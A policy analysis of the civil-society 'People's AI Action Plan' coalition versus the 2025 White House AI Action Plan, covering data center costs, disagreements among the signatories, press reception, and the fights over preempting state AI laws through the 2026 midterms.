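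A lawsuit of this kind needs no new statute. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, but in May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case go forward. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC had urged policymakers to support people who sue over AI harms, and had argued that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect generative AI. The drawback is that a lawsuit begins only after someone has been hurt.

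### A data center in a town that needs tax revenue

Suppose a company proposes a large data center in a town that has lost its factory. The center would provide construction work and, once open, employ about 20 people, a figure that Gerety suggested to Hendrix. The company wants a tax break, and the local utility would have to spend $200 million on power lines and substations.

The demands in the table come from the AI Now Institute's roadmap, which has the most detailed list. The roadmap draws on *The Costs of Data Centers to Our Communities*, the guide for residents and organizers by Kairos, MediaJustice and Free Press. The guide also identifies groups working to slow or stop construction.

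| Subject | White House plan | What AI Now would require |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | More power supply, with no rule on who pays for it | A separate rate for data centers; long contracts with minimum payments |
| Water | A possible nationwide permit without advance notice to the government | Quarterly public reports on water and energy use |
| Disclosure | No new duty to report | Public notice of contracts; the dollar value of every subsidy |
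| Local consent | Shorter federal reviews; use of federal land | Hearings and a site assessment before approval; a pause until protections exist |

The rules on electricity could make the largest difference to residents. If the utility spread the $200 million evenly over 100,000 customers, each would owe $2,000 before interest. Under AI Now's proposal, the state utility commission would put data centers in a separate customer class and charge them for the costs they cause. Because of the minimum payments, the company would still owe its share of the lines if it left early. AI Now would also have states repeal tax exemptions for data centers or cap them per permanent job. In this town, a $10 million tax break would come to $500,000 per job.

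There are good reasons to build data centers, and Hendrix's guests acknowledged some of them. Gerety said local officials were not "selling out the public", since they often need the money, and even a center with a tax break brings in revenue. Maia Woluchem of Data & Society had heard from people in eastern Pennsylvania that the alternative might be a jail or an immigration detention center. A data center that pays its full share can also lower other customers' bills by helping to cover the grid's fixed costs. If a town refuses, the company may build in the next county, which would collect the taxes while the town still shared the strain on the grid.

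AI Now calls the promised economic benefits "speculative at best". Myers West told Hendrix that the footnote links in an OpenAI paper on infrastructure were broken or led to consultants' figures she could not find in public. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their estimates, but it doesn't show that the benefits are small.

Much of what the signatories want is compatible with the White House plan. The plan would shorten federal reviews, but towns control their own zoning and states set most retail electricity rates, so Gerety's claim that the administration was clearing the way for companies with "no state oversight" goes too far. The threat to state rules comes from the plan's funding condition, which Gerety feared would punish states that protect water or electricity customers. That depends on how agencies interpret the phrase "AI regulatory climate". An electricity rate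 that applies to every very large customer is not obviously an AI regulation.

The proposals for a pause conflict directly with the plan. AI Now wants to stop large new data centers until rules are in place, and it cites the Netherlands and Chile, where local opposition led to pauses in construction. Gerety described a different aim, a state with enough power to tell a company to pay for grid upgrades and renewable energy before letting it build. A 2024 settlement in Indiana between a utility, data center companies and ratepayer advocates suggests that this can work. AI Now also cites the settlement, as a model for long contracts and minimum payments.

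### The race with China

The best argument that defenders of the White House plan have against a pause is that, if American leadership depends on computing power, stopping construction gives China time to catch up. AI Now replies that companies use this argument to escape ordinary oversight. Its example is a Virginia bill that would have made data centers report their water and energy use. AI Now says the bill failed over national security concerns, but it is more cautious in a footnote, because legislators withdrew the bill without discussing it on the record and the evidence comes from the wording of a related Senate bill.

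AI Now also argues that concentration is itself a security risk. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers in hospitals, airports and government offices around the world. In 2023 Microsoft revealed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had read the emails of senior American officials. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, compared protecting technology giants as "national champions" to the indulgent treatment of the aircraft maker Boeing before its decline.

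These are strong arguments for having several suppliers and for testing AI before the military relies on it. They do not address the amount of computing power, so the China objection still applies to a national pause. It does not apply to most of the other proposals, because measures such as a nurse's right to override a program or a ban on personalized milk prices would put the United States at very little disadvantage in a technological race.

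### Where the signatories disagree

The signatories disagree on whether the country needs more AI. Public Knowledge asked the administration for more AI research funding, a preference for open-source models in government purchasing, and publicly owned computing infrastructure. The Center for Democracy & Technology works to make AI systems fairer and more open. Stop Gen AI, as its name indicates, opposes generative AI itself. The competition roadmap would break up the dominant companies, which is supposed to produce more AI developers and better products. That fits the aims of the first two groups but offers little to people who want less AI.

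The signatories also disagree about energy. Public Knowledge wants "massive investments" in nuclear power alongside wind, solar and geothermal energy. AI Now would reject proposals to expand nuclear power for data centers. Woluchem told Hendrix that the harms of a reactor fall on the people who live around it.

On copyright, Public Knowledge lists as its first priority protecting "the rights to read and learn that make AI training possible", which is close to what OpenAI and Google requested. This position is awkward in a coalition that includes the Writers Guild of America East, because Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI to replace their work without fair pay.

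Unions have also taken different approaches to AI. National Nurses United called for a pause. According to the AI Now Institute, a Pennsylvania local of SEIU negotiated an agreement with Governor Josh Shapiro under which a board of workers oversees the state government's use of generative AI. AFT went further and, two weeks before the joint statement, announced a national academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. AFT can argue that teachers need to understand these tools before they can decide how schools should use them. But the companies funding the academy also hope to sell to schools, which gives the academy a stake in what teachers decide.

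## How it was received, and what became of its demands by December 2026

Reporters mostly used the joint statement as the opposing view in stories about Trump. O'Brien and Swenson's Associated Press story on the White House plan called the statement a "resolution" and covered the coalition only in the last three paragraphs, two of which came from Amba Kak's call with reporters. *The real winners from Trump's 'AI action plan'* (Kerr, 2025), a *Guardian* story, gave the coalition two paragraphs between figures on lobbying and praise from technology companies. Ars Technica described a "competing" plan and quoted the AI Now Institute's two directors in a passage that the institute reposted.

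The trade press did much the same. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted the coalition for the critical side of a story about "mixed reviews". Crouse (2025), in *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives*, quoted it under a heading about climate advocates and others. Kerr, MeriTalk and Crouse all quoted the same sentence about "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists".

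None of these passages mentioned a policy that a signatory had proposed. The reporters had few proposals to draw on, since the joint statement contains none.

A few outlets ran stories on the launch itself, including ConsumerAffairs (*Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development*) and MLex (*Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan*, 2025), whose readers follow regulation. Common Dreams published the fullest account, which listed the groups whose work the coalition's website featured but quoted nobody who disagreed with them.

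The administration does not seem to have answered the coalition directly. Common Dreams quotes OSTP spokesperson Victoria LaCivita promising a "strong, specific, and actionable" roadmap, but she had written that to Axios the week before, in response to a story about leaks. The closest thing to a reply came from David Sacks, who said in the White House announcement of its own plan that the country must "center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI". He may have had such critics in mind, but he did not name any.

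### The case for the White House plan

On 24 July the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of praise mostly from technology companies and trade associations, including Meta, IBM, Palantir and the Data Center Coalition. Anthropic wrote that many of that plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors found several of its requests in the text. These accounts are self-reported, and organizations like to tell their members that lobbying worked. The accounts still support the view that the drafters used what industry sent them.

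The collection may also help explain the coalition's mention of "Big Oil", which looked out of place in a statement about AI. The chief executive of Chevron praised the plan for speeding up permits and "unleashing American energy". The National Mining Association took it as recognition that coal plants are essential to American leadership in AI. The Oil and Gas Workers Association reasoned that data centers would increase demand for gas, leading to more drilling and jobs. Fossil fuel companies evidently expected to gain from the plan, but this doesn't show that their lobbyists wrote any of it.

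NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, made the broadest argument for the Trump administration's plan. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the government should ask where it can help companies and "otherwise, get out of the way" (Iyer, 2025, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*). He cited the European Union as proof that the opposite approach fails, saying it regulates eagerly and has no serious technology sector. But Europe already had few large technology companies before most of its current rules existed, and fragmented markets and scarce venture capital explain the shortage at least as well as regulation does.

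Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, thought Trump's AI Action Plan would help the United States beat China because it protected the freedom to innovate and invest. But he wanted Congress to legislate, because a future president could easily undo much of what Trump had done by executive action, a weakness the coalition might have welcomed.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wider use of data and AI, credited the White House plan with treating competition with China as a problem of infrastructure, regulation and exports together. The White House reprinted that part of Omaar's statement. The version in Iyer's collection has a second paragraph, in which Omaar wrote that Americans would need to see tangible improvements, such as lower energy bills and better healthcare, before they supported these efforts. This is close to the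 coalition's opening principle, but Omaar thought the plan had made a start with its programs for testing AI in healthcare, energy and agriculture.

### What the signatories thought once they had read it

The signatories had jointly condemned the plan before it was published, but they judged the published text separately and reached different verdicts. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called it a "missed opportunity" and "highly unbalanced", and he objected to the government acting as a "Ministry of AI Truth". But he liked the plan's support for open-source and open-weight models, its work on evaluating AI systems and its attention to their security.

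Public Knowledge found Trump's plan "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science". Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, classed the plan's research on interpretability (how models work internally), research on controlling models, and evaluations of national security risks as serious science. He also agreed with Trump's remarks at the launch defending the right to learn from copyrighted works, and regretted that the plan did not address the issue.

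EPIC found nothing to praise in the White House plan. Its director, Alan Butler, called it "yet another gift to Big Tech", and the group warned that the review of past FTC cases could put business interests ahead of consumer protection. The Climate Justice Alliance and Color Of Change, both signatories of the People's AI Action Plan, were as hostile. Unlike most critics, Color Of Change said what it wanted instead: a civil rights law with mandatory bias audits, community consent to technology infrastructure, and penalties.

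Demand Progress, whose sister organization had signed the joint statement, attacked the condition on federal funding for states. In the group's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), Emily Peterson-Cassin said the moratorium on state AI laws had "risen from the grave", though she said the group was still reviewing the plan. The same day, Demand Progress and 142 other organizations sent Trump a letter opposing the provision. In its announcement, Demand Progress exaggerated the earlier victory by saying that both chambers had voted overwhelmingly against the moratorium. The House had passed it in May 2025.

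These differences follow from what each group works on. CDT and Public Knowledge study how AI systems are built and tested, and they found something to like in the plan. Groups concerned with pollution or consumer enforcement found much less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards and did not sign the joint statement, was warmer still. Its president, Brad Carson, said the plan would increase oversight of AI while avoiding "hard and fast regulations". He welcomed its work on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and responding to AI incidents, because it could show what happens "inside the black box". But like CDT, EPIC and Demand Progress, he worried about the pressure on state laws, as did Consumer Reports and the American Civil Liberties Union. Cody Venzke, counsel at the ACLU, noted that 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. The coalition's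 opposition to preemption had far more support than the rest of its program.

### Weaknesses of the joint statement

The joint statement is open to some objections that its opponents do not seem to have made in July 2025. One is that the signatories condemned the plan without having read it. They announced that it "cannot and will not serve" the public before they could have known about the research programs that Jain and Garcia praised a day later.

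The coalition had grounds for criticizing the plan before its release. Trump's January order and the companies' submissions were public, and leaks had revealed much of the content. In a post written before the release, Public Knowledge reviewed similar evidence, along with the record of the Republican Congress and the rhetoric of Trump's advisers, and said it gave "reason to fear" a plan that left AI's future to the private sector. That wording suited the evidence, and the joint statement could have been as careful with little loss. Waiting would have lost the coalition most of its press coverage, since reporters needed an opposing view on the day the plan came out.

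The coalition also never ranked its proposals, so its website gave governors no guidance on which to adopt first. The White House plan is not ranked either, but it has the president's backing. The coalition's best defense is that a ranking would have forced its members to decide whose problem mattered most, and some would have left. In practice, the groups did settle on a common priority afterward, since most of their joint letters were about state laws.

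The coalition's statement also leaves out the danger from highly capable AI, which is harder to excuse. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who fears that AI could kill everyone, noted that the White House plan does not use the terms artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. But he thought it still prepared for such systems through evaluations, biosecurity measures and research on control. He called the plan "net helpful" and said its main fault was what it left out, though he worried about how officials might use its wording on state regulation and biased models. Lawfare, drawing partly on conversations at Capitol Hill happy hours, reported that the AI safety community "generally applauded" the plan. People worried about catastrophe therefore found more to support in Trump's plan than in the coalition's statement.

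The signatories could reply that several of their proposals would work against any kind of harm. A regulator with the power to approve models before release could reject one that helps people make biological weapons, and a right to sue does not depend on what went wrong. This is a good reply for those proposals, but competition law and union contracts will not produce the technical research on controlling AI.

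### State laws, July 2025 to July 2026

The coalition does not seem to have campaigned much under its own name after July 2025. Instead, individual signatories joined other, often larger, alliances. The table's examples include only groups from the launch-day list.

| Date | Joint action | Some of the July 2025 signatories that took part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Letter against a ban on state AI laws in the defense bill | AFT, AI Now Institute, Friends of the Earth |
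| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | AFT, Economic Security Project, Ekō, Public Citizen |
| 18 June 2026 | Letter against a House draft that would preempt state laws | AFT, AI Now Institute, SEIU, Center for Biological Diversity |

In the fall of 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress organized a letter opposing the ban from more than 250 organizations, including Mozilla and SAG-AFTRA, neither of which had signed the joint statement. The groups mainly argued that without state laws, Americans would have no way to hold an AI company accountable when its algorithms hurt someone. They also asked for "meaningful federal protections" (Demand Progress, 2025), so they were not defending state authority for its own sake.

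Congress left the ban out of the bill. The letter may have helped, but some Republican governors and members of Congress also opposed the ban, and they had more influence over their party.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. Peterson-Cassin had complained in July that the industry was getting its moratorium "via executive order". That was premature, because the White House plan only recommended a funding condition, but it fits the December order fairly well. Even so, only a court or an act of Congress could cancel a state law.

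Trump also asked his advisers for a bill that would preempt state AI laws, but told them to exempt laws on certain subjects, including child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The coalition cared about all three, but there is no evidence that it won these exceptions. The child safety exception was more likely a response to Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had attacked the original moratorium for endangering laws that protect children.

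Supporters of preemption organized too. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative group that favors small government, wrote to Congress with the Abundance Institute, the Alliance for the Future and others to ask for a temporary federal framework that would override state laws while Congress worked on a lasting one. They argued that clear and consistent rules would help innovation, competition and national security, and protect consumers. Making preemption temporary was a sensible answer to people who feared a decade without rules. It would also put pressure on Congress to pass a lasting framework, unless Congress simply extended the deadline.

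Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked against preemption. On 21 May, advocacy organizations wrote to her that they were "deeply troubled" to hear she was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom the letter describes as the House's leading proponent of preemption (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). Two weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte said it would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Trahan presented it as an answer to AI's threats to security and safety.

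Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced the reply on 18 June. The announcement treats the draft as an introduced bill that would stop states from regulating AI, but it was still a discussion draft open for comments, and the May letter to Trahan had referred to preempting "some" state laws. The June letter itself, in the copy from the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, makes a better argument. Its signers wanted a federal floor that states could build on, and wrote that a ceiling would tie states' hands "through the most consequential years this technology will ever have". If AI changes as fast as both sides believe, three years is a long time for a state to wait. The sponsors' best answer would be that a company cannot easily follow fifty changing sets of rules.

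Roll Call reported that a safety group also said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July 2026, exactly a year after the White House plan, members of both parties introduced a narrower House bill taken from the draft. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Neither the draft nor the bill appears to have become law by early December.

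### Workers, children and data centers

There was some room for compromise on work between the White House plan and the coalition. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's research on jobs, but urged the Department of Labor to involve workers in designing training and in studying AI's effects. The Partnership's founders and members include technology companies, so consulting workers was acceptable well outside the labor movement, though it is much less than letting them refuse AI.

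The labor groups' dispute with Washington also came to include preemption. In their letter to Congress, which the Economic Policy Institute published, unions and their allies asked for federal protections that could change as AI did. They warned that a "static, insufficient federal framework" would soon leave workers exposed to new tools. CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter with the AFL-CIO, although both had praised parts of the White House plan.

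*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, drew a broader range of groups. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it. In Dawn, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called this breadth striking in a polarized country.

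Five organizations from the July 2025 list are among the endorsers. Most of the coalition is missing, so the endorsements don't show that the coalition had taken up the cause of catastrophic risk. But AFT and Public Citizen had seen that they could work with people who feared superintelligence, and with conservatives, without giving up their own concerns.

The campaigners expected to find the most support on protecting children. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked several Democratic members of Congress to reject an endorsement from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections) backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) objects that the preemption the super PAC favored would wipe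 out state laws protecting children and teenagers from dangerous AI products. Whether it would do so depends on the bill. In his December order, Trump had told his advisers to leave child safety laws alone, though a state law on chatbots in general, for example, might protect children without counting as a child safety law.

The administration moved fastest on data centers, and did the opposite of what the coalition wanted. Trump's order on federal permits bound agencies from the day he signed it in July 2025. The coalition had better opportunities in the states, which could still set electricity rates and decide on tax breaks. The December order left those powers largely alone. By the fall of 2026, candidates of both parties were citing electricity bills as an argument against data centers.

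### The White House Accord and the midterms

On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" had become the administration's term for AI of every kind. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due on 31 January 2027.

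This went beyond what the White House plan had asked of companies in July 2025, but it was also close to the company-paid audits that Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC had warned against in 2023. Under the Accord, no regulator can keep a system off the market, and a company breaks no law by releasing a model despite its auditor's objections. The deadlines may also require companies to choose auditors before the standards are ready. The signers could fairly answer that audits they accept now are better than strict rules that Congress might never pass. No source connects the Accord to the coalition's efforts.

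In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These issues roughly matched three of the subjects in Kak's July 2025 complaint about jobs, air, water and children. But voters didn't need the coalition to draw their attention to electricity bills, since millions had seen their own.

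*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer, found that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted in the 2026 midterms, outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
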